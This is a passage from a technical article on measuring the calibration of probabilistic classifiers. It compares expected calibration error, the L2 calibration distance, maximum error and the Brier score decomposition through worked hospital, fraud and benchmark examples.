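The first and last rows have almost the same ECE, but the model in the first is well calibrated and its error is mostly chance variation, while in the last the event happens about twice as often as the model predicts. In the fifth row the event never happens, so every positive prediction is too high, yet the ECE is lower than in the first row. When the base rate is zero, the highest possible ECE is the mean prediction, and this model reaches it. Matsubara and colleagues point out that this also complicates monitoring. If the base rate drifts while a model is in use, as it may in fraud detection or advertising, the ECE can change with it, and an engineer who watches only the ECE can't tell whether the calibration has changed or the event has become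 rarer.

The same ceiling applies to very accurate classifiers when one computes the ECE from the confidence in the predicted class, because mistakes are then the rare event. The gap between accuracy and confidence equals the gap between the error rate and the remaining doubt (100% minus the confidence), so the ECE is at most the overall error rate plus the average doubt. A classifier that is right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 99% can't have an ECE above 0.03. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) acknowledges that where accuracy is high, a degenerate predictor that is highly confident about everything can have a deceptively low ECE. The paper reports ECE anyway, because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it as the standard.

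Calibration tends to get worse as one class becomes rarer, which also lowers the largest ECE that could reflect the problem. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied linear classifiers on data where the number of features is comparable to the number of cases. Such a classifier can often separate its training cases perfectly by pushing the hard ones past a margin on the correct side of the boundary. In a simulation with 15% of the cases in the rare class, it pushed more than half of that class past the margin. New cases are not pushed, so the rare class suffers more from overfitting, and the miscalibration grows as the class becomes rarer.

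### Small differences, large ratios

Suppose a model gives each of 100,000 cases a probability of 0.001, and the event happens in 1% of them. The model expects 100 events and there are 1,000. The ECE is

$$|0.01 - 0.001| = 0.009,$$

less than one percentage point, for a prediction that is too low by a factor of ten. Mass has nothing to do with it this time, as all the predictions share the same error. The gap is a difference between two probabilities, and a difference between two small numbers is small whatever their ratio.

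Matsubara and colleagues compare two such gaps. A prediction of 0.49 for an event that happens 50% of the time is off by 0.01, and a prediction of 0.0001 for an event that happens 1% of the time is off by 0.0099. The second prediction is slightly better by ECE, even though it is too low by a factor of 100 and few people would call the two errors comparable.

Whether the difference or the ratio matters depends on the use. If someone multiplies the probability by a sum of money, as advertisers do to work out a bid, the result is off by the same factor of a hundred. The simplest measure to add to expected calibration error is the ratio of expected to observed events, which Lane lists among the global measures. It is 0.1 in the example of 100 and 1,000 events, and 590/390, or 1.5, for the hospital. This ratio is crude because it compares only two totals, so it can equal 1 when large errors offset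 each other.

*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Sumler, Devlin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that deals with small probabilities more directly. For each case, it multiplies the difference between the prediction s and the outcome by the log-odds of the prediction, ln(s/(1 − s)), and then averages over all cases. The log-odds are zero at a prediction of 50% and grow in size without limit as the prediction approaches 0 or 1, so an error near either end counts more. For the two gaps above, the measure is 0.0004 at a prediction of 0.49 and 0.091 at a prediction of 0.0001, a ratio of more than 200, while the ECE is nearly the same for both. But the measure is still an average over all cases, so the hospital's 500 confident predictions have a weight of 5%, as in the ECE, and the total is 0.028.

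### Why a general shift does show

None of this means that ECE is insensitive to skewed predictions of every kind. If the predictions are biased, so that every bin errs in the same direction, the ECE equals the overall bias, as it did in the five-bin example. When all the differences have the same sign, one can add them first and take the absolute value afterwards:

$$\sum_b p_b\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b\bigr| = \Bigl|\sum_b p_b\,(\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{base rate} - \text{mean prediction}\bigr|.$$

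The hospital meets this condition, since one gap is zero and the other prediction is too high, so its ECE is 0.059 − 0.039 = 0.02. A model that adds ten percentage points to all its predictions has an ECE of 0.10, which reflects the full error. When some predictions are too high and others too low, the difference between the base rate and the mean prediction is a lower limit for the ECE. Together with the ceiling, this gives a range for any model's ECE before binning, from the difference between those two averages to their sum.

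People often shift most of a model's predictions in the same direction by rebalancing the training data so that a rare class appears more often, and this raises the ECE. If they discard common cases until a 1% class makes up half of the data, a model that learns the new proportions well will give about 50% to a case whose real chance is 1%. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found such a rise in models built from many decision trees, tested on five public data sets. Aggressively discarding cases harmed calibration roughly ten times as much as SMOTE, a method that adds synthetic cases to the rare class, and the harm grew with the imbalance. Recalibrating the models on held-out data brought the ECE back to about its original level.

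Class weighting, which leaves the data unchanged but counts mistakes on the rare class more heavily, raised the ECE the least in that comparison, from 0.052 to 0.058. The paper recommends it to anyone who needs calibrated probabilities. That advice is reasonable, but the average doesn't show how the increase was distributed. The ECE would rise by 0.006 if every gap grew by 0.6 percentage points, or if the gap grew by 40 points for 1.5% of the predictions and stayed the same for the rest. With a rare class, that 1.5% could include most of the cases the model flags.

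A large gap can coexist with a low ECE when the gap is confined to a small share of the predictions. Because the ECE averages absolute gaps, widespread bias raises it noticeably unless the probabilities are tiny.

### Low errors and distant curves in real data

Matsubara and colleagues also trained five kinds of model on *webpage*, a public benchmark in which the target class is rare, and kept 30% of the cases for evaluation. In a separate test, they used networks trained on ImageNet to predict only whether each of 50,000 validation photographs showed a dog, and one in eight did. The table gives the ECE with ten equal-width bins and the largest gap in any bin. The last column divides the ECE by that gap to give the largest share of the predictions that the worst bin can hold, as described above.

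| Data and model | ECE | Largest gap, equal-width bins | Largest gap, equal-mass bins | Worst equal-width bin holds at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *webpage*, logistic regression | 0.0044 | 0.313 | 0.021 | 1.4% |
| *webpage*, support vector machine | 0.0043 | 0.540 | 0.024 | 0.8% |
| *webpage*, gradient boosting | 0.0086 | 0.240 | 0.044 | 3.6% |
| *webpage*, neural network | 0.0090 | 0.434 | 0.008 | 2.1% |
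| *webpage*, random forest | 0.0234 | 0.598 | 0.119 | 3.9% |
| ImageNet dogs, AlexNet | 0.0070 | 0.150 | 0.053 | 4.7% |
| ImageNet dogs, ResNet-152 | 0.0012 | 0.188 | 0.010 | 0.6% |

The support vector machine has the lowest ECE of the five *webpage* models, under half a percentage point, but in one of its bins the predictions differ from the observed frequency by 54 points. That bin holds less than 1% of the predictions, so it adds little to the ECE. ResNet-152 has an ECE of about a tenth of a point and a bin that is off by 19 points, which can contain at most about 330 of the 50,000 photographs. AlexNet, a much older network, has six times ResNet-152's ECE, but its largest gap is smaller.

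These are upper limits on the counts. The 19-point gap in the worst bin could easily be due to chance if the bin held ten photographs, but not plausibly if it held 300. So the table shows that a low ECE and a point far from the diagonal occur together in practice, but not that every gap would persist in new data.

Equal-mass bins remove the large gaps from the table without improving the predictions. In the hospital example, ten equal-mass bins would hold 1,000 patients each. The last bin would combine the 500 patients at 0.80 with 500 of those at 0.02. Its mean prediction would be 0.41 and its observed frequency 0.21, a gap of 0.20. The ECE would still be 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, but the largest gap in the table would be half what it was. If only 50 patients were at 0.80, the largest gap would drop to 0.02.

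Matsubara and colleagues prefer their own measure, the test-based calibration error, which is the percentage of predictions that fail a statistical test. The test checks whether the outcomes in a prediction's bin are compatible with the predicted probability. On *webpage*, between 40% and almost 100% fail, depending on the model, and they conclude that none of the five models is well calibrated. Most of these failures must come from the many predictions near zero, where the differences are small in absolute terms, because the upper bins hold so few cases. The percentage also needs some caution because the test compares each prediction with the frequency in its whole bin. If a bin contains predictions from 0.1% to 5%, those at the edges may fail even when each of them is correct.

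Crowding causes a further problem on *abalone*, another benchmark with a rare class. Most predictions fall into a single equal-width bin, where their errors can cancel, and Matsubara and colleagues remark that ECE then does little more than compare the overall averages. The random forest had the lowest ECE of the five models with equal-width bins, at 0.0127. With equal-mass bins, which spread the predictions evenly across bins, its ECE was 0.0177 and the neural network had the lowest, at 0.0122.

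*AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Trichomonas vaginalis from Routine Gram-Stained Vaginal Smears* presents a classifier that detects a parasite in microscope slides. After temperature scaling, its ECE was low and its curve followed the diagonal at high confidence, where most of the predictions were. The curve deviated mainly in the intermediate bins, where the classifier also made most of its mistakes. Because ECE weights each bin by its number of predictions, the easy slides dominate the average, and it can stay low even when calibration is poor on the doubtful ones.

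*Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* reports a calibration error of 0.04 and correctly explains it as an average difference of 4% between prediction and frequency. It says the model can be trusted but needs improvement before practical use. However, some points at the lower end of its curve lie above the diagonal, where the model underestimates the risk, and the error there can be larger than the average of 4 percentage points. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to evaluation, notes more generally that a model can overestimate risk in one range and underestimate it in another. This is easy to see on a plot but doesn't show up in a summary number, so the guide treats calibration plots with confidence intervals as the key tool.

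### In defence of the average

The ECE of 0.02 in the hospital example is the average distance, across all patients, between the prediction and the observed frequency at that level. The distance is zero for 95% of patients and 40 percentage points for the other 5%, which averages to two points. The figure is correct as an average, but it misleads anyone who reads it as the error of each prediction.

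Weighting by mass also has a good statistical reason. Suppose only five patients had a prediction of 0.80 and two of them had the complication. The observed frequency would be 40% and the gap 0.40, exactly as before. Yet if the true probability were 80%, two or fewer events in five would still occur about 6% of the time, and with several such bins on a plot, one of them will often look this bad by luck. ECE gives the five patients a weight of 0.0005, so they add only 0.0002. With 500 patients, luck is out of the question: a calibrated model would expect 400 events, give or take about nine, and there were 200. (Deciding the cases in between takes a proper test.)

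The maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, is the natural alternative for anyone worried about hidden gaps. It ignores how many patients are in that bin, so it is hard to interpret unless that number is reported too. Lane notes that it is very sensitive to where the bins lie, especially in small test sets, but thinks it may suit safety-critical uses, where the worst case matters.

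Several researchers have sought a compromise by changing how the bins are weighted. Lane describes an average calibration error, introduced for object detectors, that weights all bins equally. The hospital's two occupied bins would then give an error of 0.20, but so would they if only five patients, instead of 500, had received the prediction of 0.80. Region-balanced ECE also weights bins equally, but it includes only bins with a minimum number of predictions, so it ignores any gaps in the sparse ones. The imbalanced calibration error raises each bin's share of the predictions to a power between 0 and 1 that depends on the class proportions, which gives small bins more weight without making all weights equal. All three variants give more weight to the 500 patients, but they no longer measure the average gap over predictions, as ECE does.

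Because ECE averages predictions within bins, one wildly wrong prediction hardly changes it. Sumler and colleagues say this may be desirable, since a model shouldn't be penalised heavily for one error, but they think such errors could matter much more in a model that predicts disease. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) defends ECE against the complaint that it is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the predictions can make it jump. The paper argues that noise in the data and in training prevents this in practice. If so, ECE is more stable than its critics feared, but it can still hide a large gap because it is an average.

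ECE is the right measure when errors at all probability levels matter in proportion to how many cases they affect. It suits comparing two models on the same broad mix of cases, or finding how far off a total forecast can be. Over any set of bins, the expected and observed counts differ by at most the ECE times the number of cases, which is 200 patients for the hospital. One should still compare the ECE with the base rate, because 200 surplus events are few among 10,000 patients but many compared with the 390 events that occurred.

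The calibration curve is a better guide than the expected calibration error when some range of predictions matters more than the rest, for example if the hospital calls in everyone above 0.5. It is also better when the model will meet a different mix of cases than the test set contains. The curve must be shown with the number of predictions behind each point. When a doctor sees a prediction of 0.80, the patient is one of the 500, and the relevant figure for that patient is the 40-point gap.

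## The L2 calibration distance and what it adds

In the ECE, a gap of 40 points on 5% of the predictions counts exactly as much as a gap of two points on all of them. The L2 calibration distance separates these two cases. One squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

$$L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b\, g_b^2}, \qquad g_b = \bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b\bigr|.$$

Here g_b is the gap in bin b, and p_b is the bin's mass, as before. In the hospital example, the 500 patients with a prediction of 0.80 contribute 0.05 × 0.40² = 0.008, and the other 9,500 contribute nothing. The distance is the square root of 0.008, or 0.089, while the ECE is 0.02. In the earlier example with five bins, where the gaps only range from 0.02 to 0.10, the distance is 0.049 and the ECE is 0.043.

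The 2 in "L2" is the power applied to each gap. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the general form, which raises each gap to the power q, averages the results over the predictions, and takes the q-th root. The ECE is the case q = 1. Higher powers give more weight to large gaps, and as q grows without limit the result approaches the largest gap, which is the maximum calibration error. Lane notes that people rarely use powers other than 1, 2 and infinity.

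Lightning AI's documentation computes the ECE, the L2 distance and the maximum gap for five predictions in two bins. Two predictions of 0.25, for events that didn't happen, have a gap of 0.25. Three predictions that average 0.683, for events that did happen, have a gap of 0.317. The ECE is 0.290, the L2 distance is 0.292 and the maximum gap is 0.317. The three values are close because the two bins have similar gaps.

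### One name, several quantities

Papers differ on whether a number labelled "L2" includes the square root. Lane, *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* and Lightning AI take the root, and Lightning AI calls the result "root mean square calibration error". *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) defines its ℓ2-ECE as the mean squared gap, without the root. Minderer and colleagues also omit the root in an appendix, where they switch to squares because the statistical bias is then easier to derive. Kängsepp and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable power but no root. *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) writes ECE² for the mean-square error, which is easy to mistake for the square of the ECE. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error*, define the measure with the root and then estimate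 its square.

For the hospital, the L2 value is 0.089 with the square root and 0.008 without it. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the version without the root never exceeds the ECE. Squaring is meant to expose the large gap, but a reader who takes 0.008 as a distance would think the model better calibrated than its ECE of 0.02 suggests. If an L2 value is below the ECE computed with the same bins, the root was not taken.

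The word "Euclidean" can also cause confusion. Berta and colleagues define a Euclidean calibration error as the average straight-line distance between the list of predicted probabilities, one per class, and the list of observed frequencies. With two classes, the same gap g appears once for the event and once for its absence, so the distance is √(g² + g²), or √2 times the gap, and the average is √2 times the ECE. The squares are summed over the classes of one prediction, not averaged over predictions as in the L2 calibration distance. With two classes, the Euclidean version is therefore no more sensitive than the ECE to errors that fall on a few cases. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, allow any distance between the two lists, including the squared Euclidean distance, which for two classes averages twice the squared gap.

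One can also leave out the masses and treat every point on the plot equally. The table gives each version for the hospital.

| Quantity | How to compute it | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | mass-weighted mean gap | 0.020 |
| L2 calibration distance | root of the mass-weighted mean squared gap | 0.089 |
| Its square | the same without the root | 0.008 |
| Euclidean calibration error, two classes | √2 × ECE | 0.028 |
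| Mean squared Euclidean distance, two classes | 2 × the square of L2 | 0.016 |
| Unweighted distance | root of the plain mean of the squared gaps | 0.283 |
| Maximum calibration error | largest gap | 0.400 |

(The "distance from calibration" in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) is something else: it measures how far the predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor.)

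### The mean gap and its spread

The gap differs from one prediction to another, so it has a mean and a variance. Its mean is the ECE. The variance of any quantity is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, and the mean of the squared gaps is the square of the L2 distance. Rearranging gives

$$L_2^2 = \text{ECE}^2 + \text{Var}(g).$$

For the hospital this is 0.0004 + 0.0076 = 0.0080, so nearly all of the squared distance comes from the variance. In the five-bin example the sum is 0.00185 + 0.00056, so most of it comes from the mean.

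The L2 distance thus adds the spread of the gaps to what the ECE measures. Since a variance is never negative, the L2 distance is at least as large as the ECE, and the two are equal only when every prediction has the same gap. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) proves a similar ordering for any two powers. When the error covers several classes at once, the paper's inequality includes a factor that depends on the number of classes, so the simple ordering is safe to assume only for the probability of a single event.

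The distance also has an upper limit. No gap exceeds the largest one, g_max, so each squared gap is at most g_max times the gap itself. Averaging both sides gives

$$\text{ECE} \;\le\; L_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\text{ECE}\times g_{\max}}.$$

This inequality gives an upper bound on the L2 distance when nobody has reported it. The support vector machine that Matsubara and colleagues trained on *webpage* had an ECE of 0.0043 and a largest gap of 0.540, so its L2 distance was at most 0.048. The inequality also implies that the largest gap is at least the square of the L2 distance divided by the ECE, so readers can calculate a minimum for the largest gap when a paper reports both numbers but has no plot.

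Compare the hospital with a classifier whose predictions are all off by two points:

| Classifier | ECE | Standard deviation of the gap | L2 | L2 / ECE | Largest gap is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.02 everywhere | 0.020 | 0 | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Hospital: gap of 0.40 on 5% | 0.020 | 0.087 | 0.089 | 4.5 | 0.40 |

These classifiers have the same ECE. In both rows, the lower limit in the last column equals the largest gap because every miscalibrated prediction is off by the same amount. When the nonzero gaps vary, the largest gap is higher than the limit.

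### Reading the ratio of L2 to ECE

If a share p of the predictions has a gap g and the rest have none, the ECE is pg and the L2 distance is g√p. The ratio of the L2 distance to the ECE is then 1/√p, which depends only on the share. A ratio well above 1 therefore indicates that the error is concentrated in a small part of the predictions. For the hospital, the ratio is 1/√0.05, or about 4.5. For any pattern of gaps, the share of predictions with some gap is at least (ECE/L2)². This lower bound is 5% for the hospital and 77% for the five-bin example, where every bin has a gap.

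The earlier card-fraud example shows how much this can matter for rare events. The model whose every alarm was false had an ECE of 0.002, and the one that always predicted 0% had an ECE of 0.001. Their L2 distances are 0.032 and 0.001. The ceiling that keeps the ECE low for rare events is 0.002 in this example. Since no gap exceeds 1, the L2 distance can reach the square root of that ceiling, which is 0.045.

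A low L2 distance also gives a stronger guarantee than a low ECE. No bin can contribute more than the whole sum, so its gap is at most

$$g_b \le \frac{L_2}{\sqrt{p_b}}.$$

If the ECE and the L2 distance are both 0.02, a bin with 5% of the predictions can be off by at most 0.089, while the ECE alone would allow 0.40. For a bin with 1% of the predictions, the L2 distance limits the error to 0.20, and the ECE alone sets no limit. Lane also reports that, on synthetic data, statistical tests based on squared gaps missed fewer miscalibrated models than tests based on absolute gaps.

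The ratio measures how concentrated the error is, not how large it is. A model that gives all 10,000 patients a prediction of 0.80 when 40% have the complication has a ratio of exactly 1, because the 40-point gap is the same for everyone. Small errors elsewhere also lower the ratio. If the hospital's other 9,500 predictions were each off by two points, the ECE would nearly double to 0.039 and the L2 distance would rise only slightly, to 0.092. The ratio would drop from 4.5 to 2.3, even though the predictions for the 500 patients would be just as wrong as before. It is best to look at the L2 distance first, and then at the ratio to see where the error might come from.

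Wide bins also hide how concentrated the error is. With the ten equal-mass bins described earlier, the hospital's ECE stays at 0.02, but its L2 distance falls from 0.089 to 0.063. So the L2 distance can shrink when bins merge even if no errors cancel. With B equal-mass bins, the ratio of L2 distance to ECE cannot exceed √B, which is 3.2 for ten bins and 3.9 for fifteen. A ratio near that limit means that almost all the error lies in one bin, so that bin is worth splitting further.

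### Where L2 still falls short

The L2 distance is still an average over predictions, so miscalibration in a small group can still have little effect on it, although that effect shrinks more slowly with the group's size than it does for expected calibration error. As in the previous section, only the number of patients who receive the prediction of 0.80 changes in the table.

| Patients at 0.80, of 10,000 | Gap at 0.80 | ECE | L2 | Square of L2 | L2 / ECE |
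|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.0008 | 14.1 |
| 500 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.089 | 0.0080 | 4.5 |
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.179 | 0.0320 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.1600 | 1.0 |

The flagged group is 40 times smaller in the first row than in the third. The ECE falls by the same factor, but the L2 distance falls only by √40, or about six. Most people would still find an L2 distance of 0.028 reassuring, although the model is off by 40 percentage points for everyone it flags. The squared L2 distance falls as fast as the ECE and is smaller in every row, so it is the worst of the three for spotting the problem by eye.

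The L2 distance adds nothing to ECE when the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency is the same for every prediction. The earlier model that predicts 0.001 for an event with a frequency of 1% has an ECE and an L2 distance of 0.009, and neither shows that the prediction is too low by a factor of ten. The squared L2 distance is 0.000081, which could be mistaken for a rounding error.

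Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019), in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, argue more broadly that calibration errors have no meaningful unit or scale, so a nonzero error is hard to interpret. This seems too harsh on the ECE of a single event, which can be read as the number of surplus and missing events per case, but it is fair to L2. In the hospital example, the L2 distance of 0.089 is neither any patient's gap nor the average gap. It makes sense mainly alongside the ECE or as part of the Brier score.

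### Unweighted and maximum error

Giving every bin the same weight removes the dependence on mass. With B occupied bins, the unweighted distance between the curve and the diagonal is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} g_b^2},$$

which is √(0.40²/2) = 0.283 for the hospital's two points. This matches the impression that the plot gives, since the plot doesn't show mass either. With absolute gaps instead of squares, this distance becomes the average calibration error described earlier. The maximum calibration error, 0.40 here, is as old as the ECE: *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) defined the two side by side, each over ten bins.

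Neither number changes if the hospital adds 90,000 correctly predicted low-risk patients, while the ECE falls tenfold. The price is that sparse bins count in full. Take five patients with a prediction of 0.80 that is perfectly calibrated. Only four events out of five give an observed frequency of 80%, and that happens 41% of the time. In the other 59% the gap is at least 0.20, by chance alone. If the remaining 9,995 patients had no gap, a gap of 0.20 would produce a maximum error of 0.20 and an unweighted distance of 0.141, but an L2 distance of only 0.004. (Chance still inflates L2, as it does the ECE, and researchers often subtract a correction.)

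The unweighted distance also depends on how many bins contain predictions. If the 9,500 low-risk patients had received predictions in five different bins, all calibrated, the plot would have six points instead of two and the distance would fall from 0.283 to 0.163, even though the predictions for the other 500 patients would be the same.

Manokhin and Grønhaug use a geometric variant in their measure, ECI. It divides the perpendicular distance between a bin's point and the diagonal by the largest such distance possible for the same mean prediction. The perpendicular distance is always the gap divided by √2, so the √2 cancels and the result is the gap as a share of the largest possible gap. At a prediction of 0.80, the largest possible gap is 0.80, which occurs if the event never happens, so the hospital's 500 patients get a value of 0.5. Dividing by the largest possible gap changes little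 for small probabilities, because at a prediction of 0.001 that gap is 0.999.

Someone who already knows which predictions matter can measure the error on those alone and avoid choosing weights. Vaicenavicius and colleagues define their expected miscalibration on any chosen region of predictions. For predictions above 0.5, the hospital's error is 0.40 whether one averages the absolute gaps or takes the square root of the average squared gap. A report of this error should also give the number of patients in the region.

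### The link to the Brier score

The square of the L2 distance is the calibration loss in the two-part split of the Brier score. For the original spam filter that loss was 0.080, and its square root, 0.283, is the filter's L2 distance. Forecasters often split the score into three terms, which Lane calls reliability, resolution and uncertainty:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b p_b\,(\bar{y}_b-\bar{f}_b)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b p_b\,(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}\,(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

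The symbol ȳ without a subscript is the base rate. Reliability is the square of L2, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution is large when the groups' observed frequencies differ a lot from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the data and is the score of a model that predicts the base rate for everyone.

| Model for the hospital | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
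|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.02 and 0.80 | 0.0080 | 0.0069 | 0.0375 | 0.0386 |
| Corrected: 0.02 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.0069 | 0.0375 | 0.0306 |
| Constant: 0.039 | 0 | 0 | 0.0375 | 0.0375 |

The original model identifies a group with ten times the average risk, but it still scores worse than a model that predicts the average risk for every patient. Its reliability term (0.0080) is larger than its resolution (0.0069), so the exaggerated prediction of 0.80 worsens the score more than separating the groups improves it. The L2 distance of 0.089 and its square, the reliability term, are hard to judge alone, but the square is easy to interpret when compared with the resolution.

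The split is exact only if the predictions within each group are identical. Lane points out that when every prediction is different, each case forms its own group and the reliability term equals the whole Brier score. Binning avoids this, but the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. In the earlier bin with predictions of 0.64 and 0.76, whose errors cancelled, the terms add up to 0.210, while the Brier score of those 100 cases is 0.194.

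Calibration loss is only one part of the Brier score, so the L2 distance can't exceed the square root of that score. Calculating the root requires no bins, and Lane recommends reporting it next to binned measures when there are few cases. For the hospital, the root is 0.197, a loose but dependable upper limit on the L2 distance of 0.089.

The ECE doesn't fit into a split like this. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) attribute this to the absolute value, which isn't one of the error functions that divide into a calibration term and a remainder. For example, if an event happens 70% of the time and a forecaster predicts s, the average absolute error is 0.7(1 − s) + 0.3s, or 0.7 − 0.4s. This is lowest at s = 1, so a forecaster would score best by claiming certainty. Berta and colleagues prove that no fixed proper score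 has the ECE as its calibration term, but they recover the ECE by letting the score change with the prediction.

Chidambaram and Ge therefore advise anyone who reports a calibration error to use the L2 version and report the Brier score alongside it. Their experiment shows why the Brier score matters. They took a vision transformer that was right on 85% of ImageNet photographs and replaced its confidence in every prediction with a single constant, the model's accuracy on held-out images.

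| Version | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| One constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant is the best method in the table by ECE and accuracy, although it tells a user nothing about which photographs are doubtful. The L2 distance would not have revealed this problem, because it equals the ECE when every photograph gets the same confidence. Only the Brier score reveals it, and that score must be computed over all the classes. A model that is always wrong but spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes has a confidence of about 0.001 and an accuracy of zero, so the squared error of the confidence alone is close to zero.

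*Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* argues for averaging the absolute gap between prediction and observed frequency rather than its square. Suppose a decision has a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the event happens. If someone calculates the expected payoff from the prediction instead of the observed frequency, the error is at most the gap, so the ECE is the average of the largest possible errors. Doubling the gap doubles the harm here, and squaring would overstate the increase. Both arguments seem right, for different purposes. The ECE suits a statement about average harm, while L2 is better for warning that the harm falls on a few cases or for explaining what makes up a Brier score.

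### Direction and scale

Squaring a gap or taking its absolute value discards its sign. The signed calibration error keeps the sign and is −0.02 for the hospital, where the predictions are too high. Lane notes that if the absolute value of the signed error is smaller than the ECE, the predictions are too high in some places and too low in others. The ratio of expected to observed events shows how large the error is relative to the number of observed events, which a difference alone does not show.

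The split by Berta and colleagues, applied earlier to the five-bin example, separates overconfidence from underconfidence. With c(f(X)) for the calibration curve at the prediction, and d equal to 1 for predictions above 50% and −1 for those below, the overconfident part is

$$E\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\; d\,(f(X)-c(f(X)))\bigr)\bigr].$$

The underconfident part has the opposite sign inside the maximum. The next table shows all of these measures for the hospital and three simple classifiers. The second and third classifiers each make their two predictions equally often.

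| Predictions → observed frequencies | ECE | L2 | Signed error | Expected / observed | Overconfident part | Underconfident part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital: 0.02 → 0.02, 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.089 | −0.020 | 1.5 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 0.90 → 0.75, 0.10 → 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.150 | 0 |
| 0.70 → 0.60, 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | −0.100 | 1.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.009 | +0.009 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0 |

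In the second row, the signed error and the expected-to-observed ratio both look perfect, and only the split between over- and underconfidence reveals the fault. In the third row, the predictions are ten points too high. The signed error shows this, but the split divides the error evenly between over- and underconfidence. Only the ratio makes the last row look serious.

The last row also shows that sources use "underconfident" and "overconfident" differently. Lane describes a model with a ratio below 1 as underconfident, because it predicts too few events. The same model is overconfident by Berta and colleagues' definition, because it gives a 99.9% probability that the event won't happen and is right only 99% of the time. Below 50%, a predicted probability that is too low is also overconfident in this second sense, so it is safer to write "too low" or "too high".

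One can also compute the ratio of expected to observed events for each bin. For the hospital's 500 patients it is 400/200, or 2. The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic, a long-established check in medical research, combines this sense of scale with squared gaps. Sun and colleagues show how close it is to the squared L2 distance. Both add up the squared differences between expected and observed counts, but L2 divides them by the number of cases in the bin, and Hosmer–Lemeshow by the expected counts of events and non-events. Per case, the contribution of a bin is then

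$$p_b\,\frac{g_b^2}{\bar{f}_b\,(1-\bar{f}_b)}.$$

The denominator is small when the prediction is near 0 or 1, so the same gap counts for more there. A prediction of 0.001 with a frequency of 0.01 gives a value of 0.081. A prediction of 0.49 with a frequency of 0.50 has a slightly larger gap but gives only 0.0004. The full statistic multiplies these values by the number of cases, so even a trivial gap produces a large total in a large enough data set.

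## Estimating calibration error from limited data

A perfectly calibrated classifier almost never has an ECE of exactly zero, because the frequencies in a finite sample differ from the true ones by chance. Suppose a classifier correctly gives 67 cases a probability of 50%. The expected number of events is 33.5, but the actual number typically differs from that by about four, which moves the bin about six percentage points off the diagonal. ECE and the L2 calibration distance both discard the sign of each gap, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out.

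### How much error comes from noise alone

The L2 distance, the root of the mass-weighted average squared gap, is the easier of the two to work out. Take a perfectly calibrated classifier and a bin that holds n_b of the n cases. A case with prediction f has the event with probability f, so its outcome has variance f(1 − f). Write v_b for the average of f(1 − f) in the bin. The observed frequency is the mean of n_b independent outcomes, so its variance is v_b/n_b, and this is also the expected squared gap. Weighting each bin by its mass gives

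$$E\bigl[L_2^2\bigr] = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\cdot\frac{v_b}{n_b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b.$$

For predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(1 − f) averages 1/6. With 15 bins and 1,000 predictions, the expected square is 15/(6 × 1,000) = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

The bin's size n_b cancels in this formula because a sparse bin's smaller weight exactly offsets the extra noise in its frequency. The noise in the squared distance therefore depends on how many bins contain predictions, not on how the cases are divided among them.

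The ECE uses the average absolute gap instead. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages about 0.80 times its standard deviation. Across these 15 bins the standard deviation averages 0.048, so noise alone gives an ECE of about 0.038. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

| Predictions | Bins | ECE from noise alone | L2 from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
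| 1,000 | 15 | 0.038 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.070 | 0.091 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

Halving the noise requires four times as many cases or a quarter as many bins. Predictions near 0 or 1 produce less noise because f(1 − f) is 0.25 at a prediction of 50% but 0.02 at 2%.

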